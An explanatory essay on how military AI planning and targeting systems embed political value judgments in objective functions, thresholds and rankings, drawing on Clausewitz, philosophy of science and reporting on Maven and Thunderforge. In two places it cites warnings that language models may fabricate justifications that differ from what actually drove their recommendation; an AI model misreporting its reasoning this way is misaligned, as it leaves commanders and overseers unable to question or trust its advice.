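# Political value judgments hidden inside AI military recommendations

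## How a planning system turns aims into a recommendation

Military planning turns a political leader's aim, such as reopening a shipping lane or pushing an army back over a border, into orders that forces can carry out. Staff officers do most of this work. They draw up several candidate plans, called courses of action, estimate how each would go, compare them and recommend one to a commander. Software has helped with this since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Early decision-support systems (software that informs or recommends military decisions but does not carry them out) relied on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn from data, and some now include language models (AI systems trained on text, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini).

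Any recommendation from this process contains predictions about how likely a plan is to work, how long it will take, and how many people it will kill. It also contains value judgments about what matters and how much, such as whether finishing two weeks sooner is worth another hundred lives. Events can show that a prediction was wrong, but they do not settle a value judgment in the same way. Such judgments belong to political leaders, on the principle usually credited to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz that political purpose governs war. A leader who receives only a ranked list of plans gets the predictions and value judgments already mixed together.

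### From an aim to a ranked list

US doctrine divides planning into seven steps, and the contents page of the Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* follows them in order. The staff initiate planning, analyze the mission, develop courses of action, wargame them, compare them, get one approved and write the plan or order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, in the edition that replaced the August 2011 one, requires the combatant commands (the large headquarters that run US operations) to offer several feasible options for the defense secretary to decide on. It also requires planners to identify operational and strategic risk for decision-makers.

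Stripped down to what a computer might do, the sequence has four parts:

1. List the courses of action.
2. Predict what would happen under each.
3. Score the predicted outcomes, so that unlike things (days, ships, lives) become comparable.
4. Rank the plans by score and recommend the top one.

A planning system may report all its predictions to two decimal places, but their quality varies a great deal. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human behavior, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A system can use physics to predict how far a missile will fly, but it has little training data for predicting whether the other side's government will widen the war after the missile lands, because wars are rare.

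Value judgments influence a recommendation mostly through scoring, even when no AI is involved. Staff officers often compare plans in a decision matrix. They rank the plans on each criterion, with 1 for the best, multiply each rank by a weight for how much the criterion matters, and choose the plan with the lowest total. A 2016 article in the US Army bulletin Army Chemical Review gives an example with two plans and two criteria. Plan A ranks first on the more important criterion and second on the less important one, while plan B does the reverse. Without weights, they tie at 3. If the staff double the weight on the more important criterion, A wins by 4 to 5. If they double the other weight instead, B wins by 4 to 5. The article presents the second weighting as improper, and it is, because it contradicts what the staff had already decided about importance. The arithmetic works with either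 weighting, so it can't supply that decision.

### Written formulas and learned priorities

When software scores plans with an explicit formula, planners call the formula an objective function, and the plan with the best score becomes the recommendation. The function's weights set how much one unit of a good or harm counts. It may also come with constraints, which are limits a plan may not cross whatever its score. Wood and colleagues quote the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, that the right thing for a machine to do "is defined by the objective that we provide to the agent". This applies quite literally to a military planning system. If the objective leaves out the patience of allies, the system selects the right plan without taking allies into account.

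A major advantage of a written objective function is that people can read it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes traditional systems as rule-based, meaning they follow a programmed sequence and give the same output for the same input, as when calculating an aircraft's range from fuel and speed. An official who disagrees with a weight in such a system can find the line, change the number and run it again. The same paper describes systems that learn from data as operating like "black boxes", because the path from input to output is often hard to follow. A program that learned to rank plans from a staff's past choices would pick up that staff's priorities along with its expertise, without anyone having written those priorities down.

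A language model may have no scoring formula. It generates its answer a fragment of a word at a time, using billions of numerical parameters that its developer adjusted in training, first on enormous quantities of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. If a commander asks which of three plans is best, it will name one. That choice in effect weighs deaths against delay, and delay against the danger of a wider war, but no single parameter records how much weight a civilian death received, so the commander cannot look it up. If asked for reasons, the model will give some, and they may be sensible. But CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications, so the stated reasons may differ from whatever produced the choice.

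The two kinds of system are likely to be used together. For example, a language model might draft the plans and a simulation with a written score might test them. An official who audits the score and finds it reasonable will then have checked only some of the value judgments, because others affected which plans the language model sent to the simulation.

In its Artificial Intelligence Strategy of January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main test in procurement. Such a benchmark can catch a model that gets facts wrong, but it is less clear what it could do about the weight a model gives sailors' lives relative to civilians' lives, since there are no correct answers to score that against.

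### What is in use by late 2026

Thunderforge is the American project that comes closest to automating the whole sequence. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced the contract in March 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). Scale AI leads the work, with software from the arms maker Anduril and a language model from Microsoft. The military wanted a tool that would draft operations plans, automatically wargame courses of action, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first, for large tasks such as developing campaigns and allocating resources across a whole theater.

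Two months later, Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, as saying that the command was already using a language model "for courses-of-action assessment". Scale AI's advertisement for its own product, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, refers to results at both commands. Researchers also publish designs of the same general kind, including *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026).

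The Maven Smart System is far bigger, and US forces have used it in a war. The software company Palantir builds it. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used AI to spot objects in drone video. Every US combatant command now uses the system, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that it had more than 50,000 users and served decision-makers from the forward-deployed operator to the president.

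Much of what Maven does supports low-level decisions. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an operator selects a target that the software has detected. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Language models have extended the software to higher-level decisions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said much the same about drafting courses of action.

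The US and Israeli campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit within 24 hours, and Stanley's testimony puts the total at more than 13,000. Official statements confirm that Maven played a part, but the details of what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven come from the press. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the Washington Post for the claim that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. To prioritize that many targets, a system needs some rule, written or learned, for what comes first.

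Maven has since stopped using Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply chain risk. In September 2026, under secretary Emil Michael said that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

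If Maven's language model had worked from a written objective function, changing suppliers would have left the weights in that function unchanged. Because the priorities were unwritten, when ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude, their tendencies to favor certain plans replaced Claude's. The Department of War's strategy also calls for deploying vendors' latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, so the priorities may shift again with each update. They may also barely change, since models from different companies could well recommend the same plan in most cases. Finding out would require testing, because user satisfaction and speed don't measure whether the priorities have changed.

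At least one failure in the war may have come from bad information rather than a value judgment. According to Breaking Defense, a strike on the first day killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. If that account is right, better data could have prevented the failure. Even with correct data, the planners would have had to make a value judgment about how many deaths at the school were acceptable to destroy the base.

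### A strait, three plans and a formula

The following example and its numbers are invented. The example does not describe the Strait of Hormuz, which O'Connor reported as still effectively blockaded in November 2026.

A hostile neighbor has blocked a strait, and a government tells its armed forces to reopen it. The staff produce three plans and predict the outcome of each.

| Plan (invented) | Chance of success in 30 days | Own deaths | Civilian deaths | Chance of wider war |
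|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strikes on the mainland | 0.90 | 200 | 1,500 | 0.10 |
| B: armed escort | 0.75 | 400 | 150 | 0.03 |
| C: blockade and talks | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 0.01 |

Suppose that the system's designers have written this objective function:

score = 1,000 × chance of success − 0.5 × own deaths

Plan A gets 900 − 100 = 800 points, plan B gets 750 − 200 = 550, and plan C gets 500 − 25 = 475. The system recommends the strikes by a margin that looks decisive.

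Now charge 0.25 of a point for each civilian death as well, and leave everything else alone.

| Plan (invented) | Score without civilian deaths | Charge for civilian deaths | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strikes on the mainland | 800 | 375 | 425 |
| B: armed escort | 550 | 37.5 | 512.5 |
| C: blockade and talks | 475 | 12.5 | 462.5 |

The escort now ranks first and the strikes fall from first place to last, although no prediction has changed. With a penalty of one full point per civilian death, plan C scores highest, with 425 points against 400 for B and minus 700 for A. Each of the three plans is therefore "optimal" under some weight, and an intelligence officer checking every figure in the table of predictions would find no errors.

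The weights determine how much of one outcome offsets another. One extra percentage point of success is worth 10 points, enough to offset the deaths of 20 of the state's own people. In the original formula civilian deaths have a weight of zero, so plan A would score 800 even if it killed 15,000 civilians. With the penalty of 0.25, a civilian counts for half as much as one of the state's own, and an extra percentage point of success would offset up to 40 civilian deaths. A minister might find these ratios reasonable or appalling, but the designers had to either pick a number or leave the term out, which has the same effect as setting it to zero.

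Constraints also change the recommendation. The original formula gives no weight to civilian deaths. Adding a rule that no plan may kill more than 1,000 civilians excludes Plan A, and Plan B wins with a score of 550. Replacing that rule with a cap of 100 own-side deaths leaves only Plan C. A cap ignores deaths below its limit, so under the first rule a plan that killed 999 civilians would lose no points for them.

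### Where the values get in

The weights are the easiest place to look, since they are numbers in a formula. There are at least six others.

- The measure of success. "Reopened" could mean that one escorted tanker has got through, or that insurers will cover ordinary ships again, or that the neighbor has signed an agreement. The strikes might do well on one of these and badly on another. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar point about the Iran war to O'Connor. The targeting systems served mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, in Feldstein's view, and did not address whether a faster pace of strikes leads to victory.
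- The constraints. Someone decides which harms get an absolute limit and which only a price, and then where the limit goes. The law settles some of this and leaves a good deal open.
- Omissions. The chance of a wider war is in the table but in neither version of the formula, so plan A's risk, ten times that of plan C, costs it nothing. The allies are not in the table at all. An omission need not be anyone's intention. According to Defense One, Stanley said that the Iran war had exposed a gap in the Pentagon's planning: it lacked a good way to check operations against the munitions it would have over 90 days. If a planning tool leaves stocks out, it treats the last interceptor as no more precious than the first.
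- Risk attitude, meaning how much worse a decision-maker counts a chance of disaster than its average cost. The 200 own deaths under plan A are an average. They could stand for a near-certain 200, or for a one-in-ten chance of losing 2,000 and otherwise nobody. The formula gives both the same score, and many governments would not. Leaders do sometimes state such an attitude openly. In the January 2026 strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly on AI "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That was a judgment about adopting the technology, and it came from the official with the authority to make it.
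- The time horizon. Thirty days favors force over talks. Suppose that by day 90 plan C had a 0.85 chance of having reopened the strait and plan A still 0.90, with the deaths unchanged. The original formula would then give C 825 points and A 800. (Plan B, with 400 own deaths, could not pass 800 even if it were certain to work.)
- The choice of options. A system can rank only the plans on its list. If nobody, human or machine, proposed a joint escort with neutral navies, it cannot win, whatever the weights.

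A commander who picks one of three plans offered by an AI system is choosing only among those three, using figures for the outcomes that someone thought worth predicting. This is so even if humans make every final decision, as officials tend to promise when asked about the risks of military AI. That promise may well hold. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement that opens CSET's 2026 study of these tools. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* makes the same promise for newer AI agents, which scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options within seconds, while commanders keep every decision.

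## The view that no military recommendation is purely technical

A commander who makes the final choice among plans controls the politics of that choice only if the plans themselves are free of political judgments. One long-standing view holds that they never are. Its proponents accept that planning takes expertise and that many planning questions have right answers, but they deny that anyone, officer or machine, can get from facts about forces and terrain to a recommendation without deciding what the war is for and what sacrifices it justifies. Arguments for this view come from military theory and, independently, from the philosophy of science.

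### Clausewitz on war and policy

The classic statement of this view is in Clausewitz's *On War* (Book 8, chapter 6B), which describes war as a continuation of political dealings with other means mixed in. Political relations between governments continue even after they stop exchanging diplomatic notes. War has "a grammar of its own, but its logic is not peculiar to itself". The grammar covers what works in fighting, such as how to besiege a fort. The logic is the reason for doing any of it, and it comes from policy. For example, the grammar alone implies that a general should nearly always pursue a beaten army. But when Austria fought Napoleon in 1813 and 1814, it wanted France to survive as a counterweight to Russia, so a completely successful pursuit could have been a mistake.

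Clausewitz thought it irrational for a government to ask soldiers for a "purely military opinion" on what the cabinet should do, and even more absurd to give a general a list of the available means and ask for a purely military plan. People often picture planning software working in a similar way, taking in data on forces, munitions and maps and producing a plan. But no one can tell from an inventory of missiles how many of them the aim is worth.

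Clausewitz applied the same principle to a staff exercise in December 1827. Carl von Roeder, a Prussian staff officer, had sent him problems set by the chief of the General Staff, with proposed solutions. The problems described the armies in an imaginary war between Austria and Prussia, but not what either state wanted. Clausewitz replied in two letters that he could not properly judge the solutions without the political setting. Austria would fight differently if it wanted one province than if it wanted to destroy Prussia, and the best Prussian defense would depend on which it wanted.

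Clausewitz conceded that nobody posts sentries or sends out patrols for political reasons, but he wrote that policy has great influence on the plan for a war or a campaign, and "often even for a battle". Nielsen (2001), in *Political Control Over the Use of Force*, points out that this last phrase blurs the distinction between political and purely military decisions. Planning a battle usually counts as tactics, so strategy can't simply be left to politicians and tactics to soldiers. She adds that in a war for limited aims, even tactical operations may be political. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the way a destroyer stopped a freighter, ordinarily the navy's business, could have started a nuclear war. President Kennedy involved himself in the operational details of the naval blockade, while the navy's chief resisted the defense secretary's repeated requests for such details.

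This view complicates any system that sends "strategic" decisions to leaders and "routine" ones to operators. Such a system needs a fixed boundary between the two, but a decision's political importance depends on the war in which it is made.

Clausewitz explained why some plans look purely military. In a passage quoted in Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works*, he says that the stronger the motives for a war, the less political it appears. In a war for survival, almost everyone on one side agrees that the enemy's army must be destroyed. A plan to destroy it then seems technical because hardly anyone disputes the aim.

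His account has gaps. He assumed that policy represents the interests of the whole community and that leaders understand the military instrument they are using. As Nielsen notes, he gave commanders little guidance for when a leader's orders are self-defeating. He also would not claim that anyone could easily compare losses of resources, territory and lives, as an objective function has to do.

Antulio Echevarria makes a broader objection in *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* (Echevarria, Smith and colleagues). He argues that scholars have overemphasized the primacy of policy and underemphasized the other two elements in Clausewitz's account of war, hostility and chance. In Vietnam, one school of American strategists treated political purpose as the only element that mattered and assumed that the policy was intelligent. This is a good reason to doubt that political control produces good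 strategy. But it does little to show that a recommendation can be purely technical, because a planner who must also judge the public's passions has to make even more nontechnical judgments.

### Moltke's separate sphere

Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who led the Prussian and then the German General Staff from 1857 to 1888, admired Clausewitz but still drew a boundary between strategy and policy. In an essay of 1871, he accepted that policy determines whether a war begins and has a decisive influence on how it ends. Between those points, he wanted strategy to pursue the highest aim that the available means allowed, independently of policy. His position was reasonable, because war is unpredictable, opportunities pass within hours, and a minister who has never moved an army may order something impossible.

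The siege of Paris had just shown the difficulty. In the winter of 1870–71 Chancellor Bismarck wanted to bombard the city, fearing that neutral powers would intervene if the siege dragged on. Moltke preferred to starve it out and objected that the heavy guns did not yet have enough ammunition. He was qualified to judge the ammunition supply, but whether Prussia could safely wait several more weeks also depended on how likely intervention was and how much harm it would do, and his expertise did not settle those questions. His formula also contains a value judgment. An army that pursues the highest aim its means allow will try for total victory unless someone stops it, even if the government would have accepted less.

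According to *War Without Policy* (Pfitzner, 2022), the Imperial German army venerated Clausewitz but rejected his most important claim, accepting only in a vague, philosophical way that war was a political act. American officers long held a similar view, which Bassford gives as "Strategy begins where politics end". The US war colleges adopted *On War* as a key text only between 1976 and 1981, after Vietnam. The political scientist Samuel Huntington built a more careful theory of civilian control on a similar division of labor.

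After President Truman dismissed him during the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur told Congress that once war is forced on a country, it must apply every available means to end it swiftly. For MacArthur, those means included a naval blockade of China. He was asking politicians not to interfere in strategy, but his strategy was also a proposal about how much risk of a larger war the United States should run.

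### Cohen's unequal dialogue

If no fixed boundary exists, leaders need some other way to work with experts who know more than they do. The historian Eliot Cohen offered one in his 2002 book *Supreme Command*, a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion. All four questioned their generals closely, often on details the generals considered their own business. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides spoke bluntly and repeatedly but the civilian always had final authority.

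In one of his examples, from the spring of 1941, Churchill asked about an anti-invasion exercise called VICTOR, in which the planners had assumed that five German divisions had landed in Norfolk. He wanted to know how many ships this had taken, what had escorted them and what the Royal Navy had been doing in the meantime. Alan Brooke, who commanded the home forces, sent back reasons, and Churchill replied with more questions. He had reason to persist, even if it could look like meddling. The size of the supposed landing affected how many troops and tanks Britain kept at home instead of sending to the Middle East, so a staff officer's guess about German shipping influenced where Britain took its risks.

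Brooke also questioned Churchill. He later became head of the army and spent much of the war talking Churchill out of impractical schemes, because he could not veto them.

A planning system fits poorly into this kind of exchange. Brooke could be pressed on his assumptions, and he was accountable for his answers. A ranked list gives a minister very little to question. A language model will keep answering questions, but CSET has warned that its justifications may be fabricated.

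In the 2010s senior American officers began calling their advice to civilians "best military advice". Jim Golby, an army officer, and Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, criticized the phrase in 2018. They argued that it encouraged officers to agree on an answer among themselves and present it for civilians to accept or reject, when the two groups should have been working out aims and options together. They also thought it made a president who disagreed seem to be rejecting expertise. An AI system that scores one option 800 and another 550 could have the same effect, and its recommendation could seem more authoritative because it is numerical.

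Cohen's examples are all leaders who did well, which is a weakness in his argument. Nielsen mentions that Hitler also overrode his generals and immersed himself in operational detail. Close questioning cannot guarantee good judgment, but it at least shows the person answerable for a choice that there is a choice to make.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on one forecast

Someone could accept that military plans involve value judgments and still hold that the intelligence behind them is neutral, because whether a site is in military use doesn't depend on anyone's values. Philosophers of science have debated this kind of claim since 1953, when Richard Rudner published "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments".

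Rudner observed that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand far more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Take a walled compound that may or may not be in military use (all the numbers here are invented). A system gives a probability *p* of 0.75 that it is. Let *F* be the harm of striking the compound when it is not in use, and *M* the harm of sparing it when it is. To keep the sums short, suppose that a correct decision either way costs nothing. The expected harm of striking is then (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected harm of holding off is *p* × *M*. Striking does less expected harm when

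*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

| Harm of a wrong strike compared with a missed target | Probability needed to strike | Recommendation at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | Strike |
| Twice as bad | 0.67 | Strike |
| Four times as bad | 0.80 | Hold off |

If software marks the compound "in use" and adds it to a strike list, it has applied some threshold of this kind, even if nobody wrote one down.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and let whoever has to act combine those probabilities with values. His best reason was that the same hypothesis can bear on many decisions. How confident we need to be that a batch of polio vaccine is safe depends on whether we mean to give it to children or to monkeys, and the scientist may not know which. Similarly, for the compound, a probability of 0.75 is enough to justify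 sending a drone to take another look, while an aid agency might route its trucks around the place at 0.1. A system that labels the site once and passes the label to everybody applies one user's threshold to all the others.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that reporting a probability of 0.75 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.75, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey thought, probably rightly, that this confused having a degree of belief with accepting a statement about it.

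Heather Douglas made a better argument in 2000, based on the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. She examined studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes it less likely that a dangerous chemical will escape regulation, but more likely that a harmless one will be restricted. Scientists then had to choose a model of what happens at low doses, which carried similar risks of error in both directions. These choices affected the final figure.

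The compound's 0.75 could have arisen in a similar way. Suppose the system starts from the share of similar sites that turned out to be in use, then adjusts for the heavy trucks seen there on three nights. Trucks appear in that pattern at 60% of sites in use and at 20% of the others, so the sighting triples the odds. If "similar sites" means buildings in or beside military bases, half were in use, and the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. If the term also covers former military buildings that have become schools and clinics, only a quarter were in use, and the odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1, a probability of 0.50. A minister who considers a wrong strike twice as bad as a missed target would strike at 0.75 but not at 0.50.

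More data might settle which comparison group to use by showing that one predicts better than the other. Douglas's argument applies when the data have not settled it and someone has to choose anyway. In her later work, she says explicitly that values may affect how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence.

Her argument also applies to the outdated intelligence reportedly behind the strike on the Iranian school. Somebody has to decide how old information can get before a targeting system stops relying on it. A stricter limit would mean more missed targets but fewer strikes on buildings that have changed hands.

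### Can Jeffrey's reply rescue a system that recommends?

Taken strictly, Jeffrey's reply does not show that a military recommendation can be purely technical, because software that recommends a strike does what he told advisers not to do. His reply is better read as advice to build a tool that only reports probabilities.

Such a tool could be quite helpful. At a probability of 0.75, striking does less expected harm as long as a wrong strike is less than three times as bad as a missed target. A minister can think about that ratio without knowing anything about trucks. At 0.99 the ratio would be 99, and most ministers would decide quickly, so the hidden value judgment hardly matters in clear cases. The tool could also report the result for both comparison groups: striking does less expected harm if the ratio is below 1, holding off does less if it is above 3, and in between the answer depends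 on which group is the right one. Gregor Betz, a philosopher who defends value-free advice, argued in 2013 that experts can hedge in roughly this way until what they report is beyond reasonable doubt. The drawback is that the uncertain range may cover exactly the ratios on which reasonable ministers differ, and someone still had to decide that two comparison groups were worth reporting.

The compound is the easy case, because it involves one yes-or-no fact. A campaign plan rests on hundreds of forecasts, and even perfect probabilities for all of them would not cover the outcomes that nobody chose to forecast. (Charles Hitch and James Schlesinger, economists who worked on Cold War defense planning, had related worries about measures of success.)

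Speed is a further problem. If Claude helped prioritize roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, as the press reported, it is very unlikely that any leader weighed a probability against the harm of an error for each one. At that pace, someone has to set the probability threshold in advance, perhaps without thinking of it as policy.

Jeffrey's division of labor also requires a decision-maker who already has values to combine with the probabilities. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, doubt that leaders deciding whether to start a war are in that position. They contrast AI advice with cryptography. People who encrypt messages know that they want secrecy, and if the enemy reads a message and acts on it, they can see that the encryption failed. People who use AI to decide whether to go to war often cannot specify beforehand what they want from it, beyond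 the right advice or analysis. Nor can anyone show afterwards that the advice was wrong, since nobody can observe the war that did not happen. If a state strikes pre-emptively because an AI system interpreted enemy troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody will see whether the enemy would have attacked. Leaders in this situation may discover what they value only by arguing over particular plans, as Churchill did over five imaginary divisions in Norfolk.

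## The view that leaders can state the values and let the machine plan

Churchill had time to argue with his generals about an exercise, but a minister whose forces strike a thousand targets in a day has no time for such arguments, so someone has to make the value judgments in advance. One school of thought welcomes this and holds that leaders should decide what matters and how much, put it in writing, and let the machine find the plan that best meets that standard.

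### Huntington's bargain

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington asked how a country could keep its armed forces both obedient and good at fighting. His answer was objective control, under which civilians decide when and how to use force, and officers plan and run the operations without interference. In exchange for this autonomy, officers stay out of politics. Classics of Strategy's page on the book quotes his description of an officer corps that "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" with legitimate authority. This ideal is attractive because officers who serve only the governments they agree with are dangerous.

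The bargain still shapes American officers. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks, 2020) quotes a former commandant of the Army War College saying that soldiers have been raised on Huntington's logic since they were junior lieutenants. *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) also describes his influence, but criticizes it.

Brooks credits Huntington's norms with encouraging nonpartisanship and tactical skill, but she doubts his assumption that civilian and military matters are easy to tell apart. Her main example is President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. Obama's overall goal was to prevent foreign terrorists from attacking the United States. Military leaders pressed for a fully resourced counterinsurgency campaign and seemed closed to other options. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, later described himself as a "technician"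 who needed more troops for his operational objectives. Each side had roughly done its job under objective control, since the civilians set an end and the officers chose the means. But deciding how many troops the end was worth involved both ends and means.

### Four steps, the last one human

The version of this view made for AI tries to close that gap. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, reject the choice between letting algorithms decide and letting humans decide. The three, all US Air Force officers when they wrote, divide every decision into four steps:

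1. List the alternatives.
2. Define the relevant outcomes.
3. Estimate how likely each outcome is under each alternative.
4. Decide how much each outcome is worth, on a single scale.

Machines should do most of the first three steps, with occasional human help, because they can search more options than a staff can and people are bad at combining probabilities. Only humans should do the fourth step, the value trade-off.

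Their example is a pilot hunting surface-to-air missiles, who can attack from long range or go in close. The probabilities below are invented.

| Outcome | Long range | Close range |
|---|---|---|
| Missile destroyed, pilot survives | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Missile destroyed, pilot dies | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Missile intact, pilot survives | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Missile intact, pilot dies | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Going in close adds 30 percentage points to the chance of destroying the missile and 13 to the chance that the pilot dies. It is the better choice if the pilot's death is less than about 2.3 times (30 ÷ 13) as bad as destroying the missile is good. The machine can calculate that threshold, but a person has to say whether the pilot's life should be valued above or below it.

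Jeffrey wanted scientists and decision-makers to divide the work in much the same way. The scheme also avoids one of Huntington's problems. He needed a boundary between political and military subjects, which is hard to draw given Clausewitz's remarks about battles. DeWees and colleagues draw their line inside each decision. It doesn't matter whether stopping a freighter counts as strategy or seamanship, because somebody must assign values to the outcomes in either case.

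### What a carrier is worth

To show how a commander might do this, DeWees and colleagues assign 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without loss scores 1,000, as does sinking two carriers and losing two fighters, so the commander should be indifferent between the two outcomes. If she strongly prefers one, she should adjust the points, or the algorithm will make choices that conflict with her values.

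The comparison can therefore reveal what she values. Let *C* be the value of sinking a carrier and *F* the penalty for losing a fighter. If she prefers the attack without losses, then *C* > 2*C* − 2*F*, so *F* must be more than half of *C*. If she would still give up one fighter to sink one carrier, *F* must be less than *C*. With *C* fixed at 1,000 points, these two answers put *F* between 500 and 1,000, and more questions would narrow the range.

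The original two numbers commit her to much more than she may have noticed:

- Sinking five carriers and losing eight fighters also scores 1,000, even if those eight were all that protected her own fleet.
- An even chance of sinking two carriers or none is worth exactly as much as the certainty of sinking one.
- A fighter costs 500 points whether the pilot dies or a helicopter picks him up.
- A carrier is worth 1,000 points on the first day of the war and also in a week when the two governments are negotiating a ceasefire.

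A more detailed formula could fix all of these problems. For example, it could give more weight to each lost fighter than to the one before, and count the loss of the pilot separately. Defenders of the view can also fairly say that a commander who decides by instinct has similar commitments, and that nobody can list them.

The ceasefire is the strongest case for this view. If sinking a carrier would wreck the talks, the government could change the value of sinking one from 1,000 to −5,000, and every plan that did so would drop down the list. Clausewitz wanted policy to influence even a battle, and it is hard to think of another method that would apply a policy change to hundreds of plans in an afternoon.

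### Why written values might strengthen control

Leaders usually have to infer a human staff's priorities from the plans it produces. If the planners in 2009 had worked from a written formula, Obama could have read and changed the weights it gave to reducing the terrorist threat and to sending each additional brigade.

Writing values down also creates a record of who chose them. DeWees and colleagues expect commanders to document judgments such as accepting a 12 percent chance that someone will not survive a mission because the target is worth it. Few officers would want to sign such a statement, but it would let an investigator trace the decision to a person. Subordinates, and perhaps autonomous machines, could also act on the same values when the commander was out of reach. DeWees and colleagues think this would reflect a leader's values better than even the most carefully written rules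 of engagement. That is plausible for situations the leader foresaw, because stated values can be used to judge whether firing is worth it, while rules of engagement only define when it is allowed.

DeWees and colleagues leave it to commanders and operators to set the values, and say little about elected leaders. If a general sets the value of a carrier, the formula may reflect the military's priorities very well, but not necessarily those of elected leaders. To preserve the primacy of policy, political leaders would have to set the politically important weights themselves, or at least approve them.

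A more recent version relies on ordinary command doctrine instead of points. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "meaningful human control", the usual demand in debates about autonomous weapons, implies micromanaging machines. They would extend mission command to AI-enabled systems. Under mission command, leaders give their intent, set a risk threshold and define the outcomes they want, then trust subordinates with the rest. Australian doctrine sums up the orders as "what not how". Ministers would probably find this easier than assigning points. But if they ask for the strait to be reopened with low civilian casualties, the subordinate, whether human or machine, still has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to save one more civilian.

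### Cheaper prediction and the political corporal

Economics offers another reason to expect humans to keep the important part of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) separate predictions from value judgments, which they call "judgment". Judgment complements prediction. When machines make prediction easier, organizations make more predictions, and somebody has to decide what the possible results of each one are worth. They describe defining the utility function, their term for an objective function, as the "consummate act of judgment". In war, this means specifying objectives and limits, and they think AI is of little help with that.

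They expect the best division of labor to depend on the task.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines do well (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Humans and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | Humans do better (strategy, command) |

When leaders can specify a judgment in advance, one decision can govern many cases, which is what DeWees and colleagues want. But when cases differ too much, people have to make new judgments as the predictions arrive. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses point to one treatment that a developer could program in, but the treatment of diabetes or depression depends heavily on the patient.

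Goldfarb and Lindsay expect war to resemble diabetes. In 1999 the US Marine general Charles Krulak wrote of the "strategic corporal", whose small decisions could have large effects. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict a "political corporal", a junior soldier who must make value judgments about what an AI system's predictions are for, while political leaders get drawn into tactics. They warn that responsibility may be spread so widely that nobody has it. Civilians and officers would both have to conduct Cohen's unequal dialogue on far more technical subjects.

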